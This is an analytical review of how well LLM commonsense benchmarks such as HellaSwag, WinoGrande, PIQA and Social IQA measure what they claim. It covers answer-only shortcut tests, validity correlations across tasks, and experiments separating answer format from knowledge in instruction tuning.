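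1. Split the questions at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train BERT-Large on the first part to pick out the real ending.
3. In the second part, replace the wrong endings that BERT-Large spots easily with other candidates from GPT.
4. Repeat with a new split until BERT-Large's accuracy stops falling.

Finally, crowdworkers saw one real ending and five from GPT for each scene, and Zellers and colleagues kept the three wrong endings that the workers found least believable. On the finished benchmark, people scored 95.6% and a fine-tuned BERT-Large scored 47.3%. The usual view, given in *HellaSwag*, a reference page from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is that the way the benchmark was built makes it resistant to shallow heuristics.

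### Why clues survived the filter

Adversarial filtering removes only the clues that the filtering model can detect. Zellers and colleagues used BERT-Base to filter a trial version of the WikiHow questions, and BERT-Large, which has three times as many parameters, still got 63% right. Today's models are far larger than BERT-Large.

The filter did not fully work against BERT-Large either. It brought accuracy down to chance on the ActivityNet questions, but accuracy on the WikiHow questions levelled off at about 40%. WikiHow endings are about three times as long as ActivityNet endings, which gave GPT more room to make a detectable mistake. WikiHow questions also make up two thirds of those used for testing.

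The crowdworkers' choices then undid some of the filtering. Before this last stage, people got only 60% of the ActivityNet questions right, because many of GPT's endings were believable. Replacing those endings raised human accuracy to 94%, but it also raised BERT's accuracy. Endings that people find unbelievable often make little sense in any context.

One HellaSwag question begins with a bearded man talking to the camera and making faces. In the correct ending, he holds up a razor and starts to shave. In the others, he eats on a ladder, scrubs the floor after appearing "via the washer and dryer", or wipes someone's face and "leads into another man playing another person's flute". Most readers could pick the correct ending without reading the question's opening sentence.

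### How common the flaws are

In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) had a language model annotate all 10,042 questions in the validation set, which most people use as the test set. In the paper's 2026 revision, that model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. It marked 85.1% of the questions as having at least one garbled or incoherent wrong ending, and 68.6% as having a grammatical error or typo in a wrong ending.

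The correct endings have far fewer errors than the wrong ones. In the original version of the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the annotator, marked 1.5% of correct endings as nonsense and 6.1% as ungrammatical. Each question has three wrong endings, so if they had the same error rates, about 4% of questions would contain a nonsensical wrong ending and 17% an ungrammatical one. Claude found nonsensical wrong endings in 84.5% of questions and ungrammatical ones in 39.4%.

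These percentages are less reliable than they look. The two annotating models, working from different prompts, differed by 29 points on grammar. Two people also annotated 100 of the questions. They agreed on whether a wrong ending was garbled in only 40 cases, which is worse than chance. Gemini agreed with one of them 79% of the time and with the other 47%. The 85.1% figure therefore depends heavily on what counts as garbled, though both models found far more faults in the wrong endings than in the right ones. Claude also found more than one good answer in 21.1% of questions, but the revision leaves that category out of its main analysis because the human annotators' choices hardly overlapped.

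The flaws seem to affect scores. Llama 3.2 1B got 62% of all questions right and 64% of those with a garbled wrong ending, which implies about 50% on the rest. Some of that gap may come from the source of the questions, because the WikiHow ones are easier for models and contain more garbled endings. Length is another clue, since the same model got 72% right when the correct ending was the longest option and 59% when a wrong ending was the longest.

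Claude judged that no ending made sense in 4.1% of the questions. Qwen2.5 32B still chose the official answer to 83% of these when given all four options together. Unless Claude misjudged most of them, the model was picking the least bad ending.

Other benchmarks have such problems too. The revision introduces a set of benchmark checks called BenCheck and also looks at grammar in other commonsense tests. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored higher on PIQA questions when the wrong options contained errors. WinoGrande's options had no such errors, and mistakes in its sentences made the task harder.

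### What changes when the question disappears

Chizhov and colleagues then ran ten models on HellaSwag with and without the questions. Eight had between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and two were instruction-tuned models with 32 billion. Without the question, a model saw only the endings and, for the video questions, the first word or two of the sentence. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. The result was similar when "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text replaced the question.

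With the question removed, 75% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the ten models, and 18% by all ten. The 75% figure means little, because if ten models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 94% of the questions. The 18% figure matters more, because ten independent guessers would all be right on only about one question in a million. The models must be responding to the same features of the endings.

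The 68% also needs a closer look, and the table gives results for five of the models. The two larger models appear twice because Chizhov and colleagues scored them in two ways, by cloze with a correction for length in tokens, and by having the model write the number of an ending ("label" in the table).

| Model and scoring | Right with question | Right without | Right only with question | Same choice both times |
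|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, cloze | 45% | 37% | 14% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, cloze | 62% | 47% | 19% | 69% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, cloze | 69% | 52% | 21% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, cloze | 84% | 62% | 24% | 71% |
| OLMo 2 32B, cloze | 87% | 65% | 23% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, label | 92% | 70% | 25% | 70% |
| OLMo 2 32B, label | 86% | 50% | 41% | 50% |

A model that understood every question perfectly would still make the same choice with and without the question whenever its guess without it was right. Chizhov and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer from the last column that the question plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases.

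Qwen2.5 32B shows how much this matters. In the label runs it was right 92% of the time with the question and 70% without. Had the two sets of answers been statistically unrelated, and the errors spread evenly over the wrong endings, they would have matched on

$$0.92 \times 0.70 + \frac{0.08 \times 0.30}{3} \approx 65\%$$

of the questions. They matched on 70%, so most of the agreement is just what two high scores would produce. For Llama 3.2 1B the same calculation gives 36%, and the actual figure was 69%. The small model really did tend to repeat its choice. Pythia 1B made the same choice 71% of the time, and more than half of those repeated choices were wrong.

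The column for answers that were right only with the question is more informative. In the runs with 32B models, it contains about a quarter of the answers in three cases and 41% in the fourth. Only 1% to 5% of answers were right only *without* the question. Removing the question therefore lowered accuracy by 22 points in three runs and 36 in the other, so the question clearly affects these models' answers.

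The effect of removing the question can depend on the scoring method. OLMo 2 scored almost the same under both methods with the question, but without it the model scored 65% by cloze and 50% by label. Cloze scoring rewards fluent text, which may help a model that has no other information to use. But Qwen2.5 lost 22 points under either method. OLMo 2 may also have responded poorly to a prompt that asked for the best ending to a missing situation, in which case some of its 36-point drop under label scoring would be a format effect.

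Memorised answers could also produce high scores without the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested for this in *Artifacts or Abduction*, using four models on HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU. They gave each model the question with four identical copies of the correct answer, or with four blanks, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Even the best scores were barely above the baseline. The test would miss a model that had memorised the text of an ending but not its letter. However, Chizhov and colleagues found that models often chose the same wrong answers with and without the question, which memorising the right ones cannot explain. They also found no significant link between how closely a question resembled its near-duplicates in HellaSwag's training set and whether a model's choice stayed the same.

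### The same test on four benchmarks

An earlier study, *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2022), shows that HellaSwag is unusual but not unique. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues ran answer-only tests on four benchmarks with Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter base model, using cloze scoring and no training on the tasks. Gopher's developers had filtered its pretraining data to remove documents that overlapped heavily with the tests, which makes memorisation less likely. The last column below gives the share of Gopher's lead over guessing that remained without the question.

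| Benchmark | Guessing | Answers only | With question | Share of lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 59% |
| PIQA | 50.0% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 76% |
| Social IQA | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 18% |
| WinoGrande | 50.0% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 4% |

By this measure PIQA is worse than HellaSwag, although people wrote all of PIQA's options. WinoGrande and Social IQA do well, but they may still contain clues that a model could learn from their training sets, as the fine-tuned RoBERTa did when it solved Winograd pairs with the nouns deleted.

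These results complicate the argument about format. Gopher scored 57.0% on HellaSwag with the question removed. It could not have done this by knowing how to use answer labels, since cloze scoring has none, or by reasoning about the scene, which it never saw. So Gopher needed neither ability for 32 of the 54 points by which it beat guessing when given the question. Li and colleagues also put up to 64 solved examples in the prompt, which should have helped if Gopher had not known the format, but its HellaSwag score barely rose, from 79.1% to 79.3%. Only its Social IQA score improved much, from 50.2% to 57.5%.

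The same applies to gains from fine-tuning. Commonsense170K includes HellaSwag's training questions, so a model fine-tuned on it is trained on many GPT-written endings marked as wrong. It may learn to recognise them, as BERT learned to recognise the machine-written endings in SWAG. To measure this effect, a researcher could run both the standard test and the answer-only test before and after fine-tuning. If both scores rise by the same amount, the model has probably become better at judging endings but no better at using the scene. Chizhov and colleagues did not compare any model before and after post-training, so their results do not show how large this effect is.

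### Right answers with wrong reasons

A model can also read the question, reason badly and still choose the right option. In *ReTraceQA*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) collected written reasoning from seven instruction-tuned models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and two similar datasets, QASC and StrategyQA, but not from HellaSwag. Three experts read 2,421 of the responses and marked the first error in each. On average, 17.9% of the responses reached the right answer despite an error, ranging from 14.7% to 24.0% across the datasets.

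That is a share of all responses in a sample that Molfese and colleagues had balanced between right and wrong answers. A second experiment better shows the effect on a benchmark score. After finding that OpenAI's o1-mini agreed with the experts on 87% of responses, they had it check the reasoning as well as the answer. The models' average score fell from 68.3% to 49.7%, so about 27% of the right answers no longer counted. Larger models generally lost less. Llama 3.2 1B fell from 49.0% to 23.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 76.3% to 63.1%. On CommonsenseQA alone, the 8B model lost only 2.9 points.

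An error in the written reasoning does not prove that the model reached its answer by a shortcut. False facts were the most common type of error, and a false remark about an option the model would have rejected anyway may not have affected the answer. The rate of flawed reasoning also depends on how it is measured. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) used an automatic score on science, maths and multi-step factual questions, and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of right answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the share of lucky answers, but that share is probably not negligible for small models.

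### Is spotting plausible text a kind of common sense?

A defender of HellaSwag can reply that choosing the sensible ending itself uses common sense. Someone who rejects the ladder and the flute in the shaving question without seeing the first sentence still relies on knowledge of what people do. On this view, a high answer-only score partly measures what the benchmark was designed to test.

Li and colleagues ran the answer-only test on six sizes of model from the same family, and the HellaSwag score rose with every increase in size, from 25.8% at 44 million parameters to 57.0% at 280 billion. Larger models know more about the world, which could explain the rise. But they are also better at noticing the habits of a particular writer, which is how Li and colleagues explain it. The trend fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right.

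Balepur and colleagues asked models to guess the missing question from the options and then answer their own guess. On HellaSwag, three of the four models did better this way than when they chose directly from the options. The options can hint at the missing scene. In one HellaSwag question, the endings involve wrapping skis, ripping off tiles, holding a Rubik's cube and pulling up roofing. Two of the four concern roofs, so the scene probably does too. The researchers also checked some guesses by hand on ARC's science questions. Of 43 guesses that were answerable and led to the right option, 42% matched the meaning of the original question. Inferring the question takes some everyday knowledge, but the researchers concluded that it could not fully explain how well models score when they see only the options.

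Other clues have little to do with common sense. When Zellers and colleagues removed the scenes from SWAG and scrambled the words of every ending, BERT still got 60.4% right. Scrambling destroys most of the description of an event, although a word like "razor" is still associated with "shaving". The 13-point effect of length on Llama 3.2 1B is harder to count as common sense, since being longer doesn't make an ending more sensible.

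The reply is therefore partly right, and Chizhov and colleagues accept that HellaSwag retains some useful signal. But Zellers and colleagues designed the benchmark to test whether a model can work out which event follows from a particular scene, which is a different ability from knowing that an event is plausible. The WinoGrande results show that a test can measure the use of context without giving the answer away in the options. Balepur and colleagues recommend writing questions in pairs, as in the Winograd challenge, to reduce clues in the options.

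## Whether commonsense scores predict performance on other tasks

A benchmark with many bad questions can still be useful if it ranks models correctly. Researchers check this by comparing its scores with an outside measure of the same ability. If the two agree, the benchmark has criterion validity. If HellaSwag measures a reusable ability to judge what happens next, models that do well on it should also do well on other tasks that need that ability.

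Benchmark scores can fail to predict performance on other tasks. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) matched questions that a model had answered correctly on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, with similar real patient cases. The model's accuracy on the matched cases was little better than its accuracy on real cases in general.

Gevers and Daelemans tested the criterion validity of WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and PIQA. They scored 23 models on the four benchmarks, a reworked version of each, and eight other tasks. The models had published weights, came from six families, and ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters.

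| Task | Group | What the model has to work out | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEI | social | what a speaker feels | 31 |
| SARC7 | social | which of seven kinds of sarcasm a remark is | about 100 |
| False Beliefs | social | what a mistaken character believes | about 192 |
| Indirect Requests | pragmatic | whether a remark is really a request | about 64 |
| Presupposition | pragmatic | what a sentence takes for granted | about 201 |
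| Implicature | pragmatic | what a speaker implies without saying it | about 121 |
| TimeDial | physical and event | which time expression fits a conversation | 60 |
| TRIP | physical and event | which sequence of physical events is possible | about 100 |

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a correlation between HellaSwag and one of these tasks might have nothing to do with common sense. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single underlying dimension accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests of maths, coding, science and general knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a figure of 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. Gevers and Daelemans therefore added three control tests that need little common sense: grammar questions from BLiMP, maths and logic questions from MMLU-Redux,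 and graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond.

### How the four benchmarks were reworked

*WinoWhat* rewords WinoGrande sentences so that the blank comes at the end. With no words after the blank to score, it compares the probabilities of the two options themselves. Ten models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OPT families scored 6 to 12 points lower on the reworded sentences. Memorisation explains little of this drop, because three of the four Pythia models also scored 8 to 11 points lower, and none of the original questions appeared in Pythia's pretraining data. But the wording and the scoring method changed together, so either could have caused the drop.

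GoldenSwag keeps only 1,525 of HellaSwag's 10,042 questions. Chizhov and colleagues removed questions with faulty language, several good endings or endings of very uneven length. They also removed any question that at least seven of ten models had answered correctly without seeing the scene. On the remaining questions, small models scored lower than on the full set and large ones scored higher. Without the scene, small models did worse than chance, partly because the filter had removed many of the questions those same models could answer that way.

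Two researchers reviewed all 1,954 Social IQA questions for *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, 2025) and judged 576 faulty, most often because the wording was ambiguous or inconsistent. Five models scored 7 to 12 points higher on the remaining 1,378 questions than on the full set. GPT-4 rose from 81% to 90% and OpenAI's o1 from 80% to 92%. The five models' scores imply that they answered only 39% to 59% of the discarded questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. Some of the gap between the kept and discarded questions may be due to selection, since the researchers also used the models' errors to find faults.

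The PIQA version in *RUPBench* (Wang and Zhao, 2024) tests robustness more than it fixes flaws in the original questions. It alters the questions in nine ways that should leave the right answer unchanged, including adding typos, replacing letters with similar-looking numbers, rearranging sentences and inserting irrelevant details.

### Reworked benchmarks predict no better

Gevers and Daelemans mostly compared rankings, using Spearman's rank correlation. If *n* models have no tied scores and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on two tests, the correlation is

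$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Identical rankings give a rank correlation of 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. For example, suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

The average correlation between the four original benchmarks was about 0.92. Between the reworked ones it was about 0.75, mostly because WinoWhat ranked the models differently. WinoWhat may be too hard to separate weak models. In the original WinoWhat experiments, the four Pythia models scored from 54% to 63% on WinoGrande, but all scored 52% or 53% on WinoWhat, so their order there was largely luck.

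The table gives each benchmark's average rank correlation with the eight tasks, using accuracy.

| Original | Correlation | Reworked version | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.379 | PIQA-RUP | 0.373 |
| WinoGrande | 0.343 | WinoWhat | 0.250 |
| HellaSwag | 0.340 | GoldenSwag | 0.335 |
| Social IQA | 0.279 | Filtered Social IQA | 0.282 |

Only WinoWhat differs much from its original, and it is a worse predictor. The largest gap was on False Beliefs, where WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.88 and WinoWhat 0.35. The lack of improvement from cleaning is less surprising given that removing the faulty Social IQA questions raised the scores of all five models that Mousavi and colleagues tested but barely changed their order. A fault that lowers every model's score by about the same amount does not change the ranking.

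The original benchmarks are not very good predictors either. On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by about six places, compared with 7.7 for two unrelated rankings of 23 models. Gevers and Daelemans also compared the top three models on each benchmark with the top three on each task, dividing the number of models in both sets by the number in either. HellaSwag averaged 0.10, little better than the roughly 0.08 expected from picking three models at random. WinoGrande did best, at 0.25, or slightly more than one shared model out of three.

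Model rankings agree more when every model first gets the same task training, so some of the disagreement may come from the models' unequal preparation for each task.

### The tasks that the scores do predict

These averages combine tasks with very different results. The significant positive correlations were mainly with False Beliefs and TRIP. Accuracy on SARC7 also rose with benchmark scores. On Implicature, higher benchmark scores went with lower macro-F1, a measure that gives each answer category equal weight, so that a model can't do well by always choosing the most common label. Scores on the control tests also predicted performance on some tasks. MMLU-Redux was a notable predictor of False Beliefs, although maths and logic questions involve no characters with mistaken beliefs.

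Gevers and Daelemans computed partial correlations to separate common sense from general ability. They used each model's size, family and control scores to predict its rank on a benchmark and its rank on a task, then correlated the errors of the two predictions. If the models that rank higher than predicted on HellaSwag also rank higher than predicted on TRIP, HellaSwag contains information that the controls lack.

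None of the partial correlations remained significant after a correction for the number of pairs tested. The one between HellaSwag and TRIP was large, but so many controls leave few degrees of freedom in a sample of 23. If family counts as five variables and the control tests as at least one more, a partial correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant even before the correction. The analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

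Gevers and Daelemans also fitted a model to five of the families and used it to predict the task scores of the sixth, repeating this until each family had been left out once. They measured the predictions by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{actual} - \text{predicted})^2}{\sum (\text{actual} - \text{mean})^2}.$$

A perfect prediction gives 1, predicting the mean score for every model gives 0, and anything worse is negative. The controls were model size and the average of the three control tests. The right-hand column shows the best result after adding the original commonsense scores, the reworked ones or both to these controls.

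| Task and measure | Controls only | With commonsense scores |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs, accuracy | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| False Beliefs, macro-F1 | −0.42 | 0.27 |
| TRIP, accuracy | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| TRIP, macro-F1 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

For Presupposition, the best values were 0.24 for accuracy and 0.08 for macro-F1. Implicature and Indirect Requests had positive values only for macro-F1. TimeDial had a positive value for accuracy, the only measure that makes sense for it because its correct answer is always in the same position.

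For emotion (CEI) and sarcasm (SARC7), every prediction was worse than using the mean. The CEI result is weak evidence that common sense doesn't help with emotion, because a score of 50% on 31 questions has a margin of error of about 18 points, and noise that large can hide a real relationship. The sarcasm result can be consistent with the positive correlations for accuracy, because a benchmark can rank models roughly correctly even when the fitted model badly mispredicts the level of an unseen family's scores.

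### Social benchmarks and social tasks

If Social IQA measured a distinct social ability, it would predict performance on social tasks especially well. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates this reasoning with maths tests. If scores on one maths test correlate no better with scores on another maths test than with scores on a geography quiz, the test is little evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. Such a test lacks what psychologists call discriminant validity.

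Gevers and Daelemans tested in two ways whether commonsense benchmarks best predict performance on tasks of the same type. Social IQA and its filtered version predicted social tasks better than they predicted other tasks. But they did not predict social tasks better than the other benchmarks did, so some social tasks may just be easier to predict from any commonsense score. The match between benchmark and task type was clearest for physical and event tasks, though it was not consistent.

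Across all pairs, benchmarks correlated less with tasks from their own area than with other tasks. This is partly due to how the tasks were grouped. Gevers and Daelemans counted all four benchmarks as relevant to the pragmatic tasks, including Implicature, whose negative correlations pulled down the average for same-area pairs. Even so, a high Social IQA score is little reason to expect particular skill in social situations.

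### What the predictions mean for the format argument

For False Beliefs and TRIP, commonsense scores considerably improved predictions about other tasks, even after controlling for general ability. They should not have done so if models differed on commonsense benchmarks only in how well they handled the answer format, so this result is evidence against the strong form of the format claim. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the controls captured general ability and how different the formats were.

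The controls were probably poor measures of general ability. Model size is a misleading measure of ability across families of different ages. In the WinoWhat experiments, OPT 66B (2022) scored 69% on WinoGrande, and Gemma 2 2B (2024) scored 68% with about a thirtieth of the parameters. The control tests also include very hard questions, on which many small models may be close to guessing. On False Beliefs, predictions from the two kinds of control together were less accurate than simply predicting the mean, so part of the large improvement came from a very low starting point.

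A poor control can make an irrelevant measure look useful. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with invented data in which hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat left it at 0.33. Ice cream sales still seemed to predict deaths because they reflected temperature differences that the ratings missed. Scores on HellaSwag and the other benchmarks could similarly reflect general ability that the control tests missed.

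The benchmarks and tasks also had similar formats. Gevers and Daelemans used cloze scoring for every test because it gives the same result every time and avoids the problems of judging free-form answers. A model that gives sensible text a high probability could do well on both a benchmark and a task for that reason alone. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that scores on False Beliefs and TRIP were easier to predict because both tasks resemble the benchmarks in content and form.

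Differences in scoring fit this explanation fairly well. For CEI, SARC7, Implicature and Presupposition, whose answer labels repeat from question to question, Gevers and Daelemans added a short statement such as "the speaker feels" before the label, then corrected for the label's probability without the question. The other four tasks were scored without these changes, and commonsense scores helped to predict all four on at least one measure. Two of the four tasks with corrected labels could not be predicted at all. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are so few tasks and their content differs.

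Still, cloze scoring involves no answer labels, so a shared ability to use them cannot explain the results for False Beliefs and TRIP. The tests might instead share a reliance on recognizing plausible text, which is a broader ability than the format argument usually means by "format".

The scoring method may also have misranked some models. *WinoWhat* lists Google's published WinoGrande score for Gemma 2 27B as 83.7%, but its own test gave 66%, below the 74% of the smaller Gemma 2 9B. An instruction-tuned version of the 27B model is among the 23 models in the later study. In a sample that small, a few misranked models can noticeably change a correlation.

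The study provides less evidence about the weaker form of the claim, that most of the gain from fine-tuning comes from learning how to answer. The nine Pythia and OPT models are base models, the 14 from the other families are instruction-tuned, and no model appears both before and after post-training. Because each family is entirely one kind or the other, controlling for family also removes any average effect of instruction tuning. The results concern what differences between models' scores mean. A similar study of post-training would have to test whether the models that gain most on a benchmark also gain most on tasks such as False Beliefs.

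## Instruction tuning with the meaning taken out of the instructions

If instruction tuning mainly teaches a model how to answer, most of the gain should remain when the instructions no longer explain the task. Kung and Peng (2023) tested this in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* with NatInst-V2, a collection of more than 800 English tasks, each with a written definition and some solved examples. They followed the recipe for TK-Instruct, then the strongest model on the collection, training T5-large (770 million parameters) on 756 tasks and testing it on 119 others.

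### Two ways to spoil an instruction

In the first experiment, Kung and Peng removed everything from the task definitions except the allowed answers. One task gives a story with a beginning, an ending and two possible middles, and asks which middle makes the story implausible. Its stripped definition is just "Label: 1. Label: 2." Generative tasks have free-text answers instead of labels, so for these they deleted the whole definition. The model saw the same kind of definition in training and in the test.

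The second experiment kept the full definitions but changed the solved example in each training prompt so that its answer had the right form but was wrong.

Kung and Peng trained models on 10 to 800 instances per task. They scored classification tasks by exact match with the correct label, and generative tasks by ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Models trained with stripped definitions did almost as well as models trained with full ones on both kinds of task. With up to 50 instances per task, models trained with wrong examples did almost as well as models trained with correct ones. At 200 instances, the models trained with correct examples did slightly better. Kung and Peng also retrained T0, another instruction-tuned model, on its own dataset, where it scored 60.7 with stripped prompts and 61.9 with the originals.

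Full definitions did have a small advantage when Kung and Peng scored classification by ROUGE-L, but part of it came from a task in which the model has to decide what a number in a text refers to, such as a year, an age or an object mentioned nearby. The label for a nearby object is "REFERENCE" plus the object's name, and this kind of label is correct 94% of the time. The definition uses the word "reference" eight times. The model trained on full definitions predicted this kind of label 55% of the time, compared with 4% for the other model, and so earned far more partial credit. Neither model got any of these answers right by exact match.

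Each experiment spoiled either the task definition or the solved examples and left the other intact, so the instructions kept some of their meaning. A prompt with a stripped definition still contained two correct solved examples, from which a model might work out the task. The models were also always trained to produce correct answers, since wrong answers appeared only in the examples inside the prompts. They could therefore have learned a good deal about the tasks without using the spoiled part.

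In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on Amazon reviews, once with the correct star ratings and once with wrong ones, then tested both versions on other tasks. The version trained on wrong ratings did as well or slightly better, scoring 16.8% against 15.9% on another set of product reviews and 4.0% against 3.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. But in their main results, the model scored 63.6% and 9.8% on these tests before any fine-tuning. If the set-ups are comparable, both kinds of training made the model much worse, so the similar scores afterwards are weak evidence that correct answers don't matter.

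### A guesser that knows only the labels

The better evidence about format comes from Kung and Peng, who compared T5, before and after instruction tuning, with a baseline that picks one of the allowed labels at random without using the question.

| | Valid answers | Exact match | Exact match among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 before tuning | 27% | 12.78% | 47% |
| T5 tuned on one instance per task | 97% | 43% | 44% |
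| Label guesser | 100% | 42.6% | 43% |

Training on one instance per task, 756 examples in all, raised exact match by 30 points. That is fewer examples than the thousand used for LIMA, a model that researchers often cite to show how little post-training data is needed. The last column divides accuracy by the share of valid answers to give accuracy among valid answers. This did not rise, so the whole gain came from giving valid answers more often.

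That calculation is approximate because the figures are averages over many tasks. In an invented example with two equally large tasks, a model gives valid answers to 50% of the questions in the first task, and 80% of those answers are correct. In the second, it gives valid answers to 4% of the questions, and 25% of those are correct. Across both tasks, 27% of its answers are valid and 76% of the valid ones are correct. If tuning made 97% of answers valid on both tasks and changed nothing else, the share of valid answers that are correct would fall from 76% to 52.5%, because the harder task would now supply as many valid answers as the easier one. T5 could therefore have become slightly better at choosing labels even though its figure fell from 47% to 44%.

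The tuned model did hardly better than the guesser, though, so there is room for only a small improvement. This complicates the format argument, because the T5 result is strong evidence that tuning teaches the answer format but no evidence that the model already had the knowledge to choose the right answer. T5 had learned to produce labels, but on average they were about as accurate as random ones. It may have been well above chance on some tasks and below it on others, which the average would not show.

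A correction for guessing makes such scores easier to read. If *s* is the score and *g* the guesser's score, the share of the available lead over guessing is

$$\frac{s-g}{1-g}.$$

For the tuned T5 that is (43 − 42.6) / 57.4, or less than 1%.

### Forcing a valid answer

Constrained decoding also separates format from the choice of answer. A program blocks every token that could not continue one of the allowed labels, so if the labels are "yes" and "no", a model that was about to write "Probably" has to write one of them instead. Every answer is then valid, so any remaining errors come from choosing the wrong label.

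Kung and Peng applied this to T0 and to TK-Instruct trained on ten instances per task. The scores on generative tasks are ROUGE-L scores and do not depend on the constraint.

| Model | Valid answers | Classification, unconstrained | Classification, constrained | Generative tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 64.6% | 34.03% | 51.31% | 27.4 |
| TK-Instruct | 96.2% | 44.29% | 47.12% | 42.2 |

T0 trails TK-Instruct by 10 points on classification and scores below the guesser without the constraint, but leads by 4 points with it. T0's overall score matches the one Kung and Peng quote for the 11-billion-parameter version, which is about 14 times the size of their TK-Instruct, so the constrained ranking is probably more sensible for classification. TK-Instruct is still far ahead on generative tasks.

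T0's gain of 17 points needs some care, because forcing a label also turns non-answers into guesses. About 35% of T0's answers were invalid at first. If the constraint left its valid answers unchanged, T0 got

$$\frac{51.31 - 34.03}{100 - 64.61} \approx 49\%$$

of the remaining questions right. The guesser gets 43% of all questions right, so blind guessing could account for most of T0's added points. A constrained score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the guesser's. Corrected for guessing, T0 achieves 15% of the available lead and TK-Instruct 8%.

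### What more data and a larger model added

T5 eventually learned more than the format. With 200 instances per task, its exact match reached 52%. Valid answers were already at 97% after one instance, so even a rise to 100% would have added only about one point to exact match after that. The other eight points gained after the first instance must have come from choosing better labels. On these figures, format accounts for about four fifths of T5's total gain of 39 points, so the weaker form of the claim holds here. But nearly all of T5's small lead over guessing appeared after it had learned the format.

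LLaMA-7B, a base model with about nine times as many parameters, gained more. It scored 4.4% on classification before any tuning, 59.2% after training on NatInst-V2 with full definitions, and 56.6% with stripped ones. Guessing among the labels would account for 38 of the 55 points it gained with full definitions. The other 17 require some ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, whether LLaMA had it from pretraining or learned it from the training answers. Removing the meaning of the definitions lowered the score by less than 3 points, so LLaMA did not need a written explanation of the task to gain most of those 17 points.

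Alpaca depended more on the instructions. It is a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, with answers generated by an OpenAI model. Kung and Peng tested it on NatInst-V2 without further training. When they stripped the definitions, its classification score fell only from 45.1% to 41.7%, but its score on generative tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8. A model can infer a lot about a classification task from a list of labels, but for a generative task with no definition it has only one solved example. Some of the drop may also reflect the change of prompt itself, since Alpaca had trained on full instructions, but Alpaca was still using the content of the definitions.

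Kung and Peng also put wrong examples into the test prompts, and every model did worse, whichever kind of example it had trained with. The largest drops were mostly on analogies, such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle". So a model can make no use of the content of examples during training and still rely on it when answering.

These results cover models with up to 7 billion parameters. Kung and Peng also note that larger models might already understand instructions to some extent after pretraining, in which case training on stripped instructions would not remove that understanding.

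### Base models that beat their tuned versions

By 2026, base models were good enough for a more direct comparison. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions, mostly on maths. They used pass@20, which counts a question as solved if at least one of 20 answers is correct. The table gives GSM8K results for five of the pairs, both zero-shot and with eight solved examples in the prompt.

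| Model | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

In the zero-shot test, the base model outscored its instruction-tuned version in seven of the eight pairs, by up to 32.67 points for Llama 3 70B. With eight examples in the prompt, each version scored higher in four pairs, and the Llama 3 70B gap shrank to 3.86 points. For Qwen3 14B, whether instruction tuning appeared to help with these problems depended on the prompt.

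The two kinds of model also answered under different conditions. For each base model, Munjal and colleagues started an answer from each of the 20 most probable first tokens, let the model write freely, and used a small helper model to pick out the final answer. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format. Their 20 answers were sampled with very little randomness, so they were probably near-copies. If so, the tuned models had little more than one real attempt, compared with 20 for the base models.

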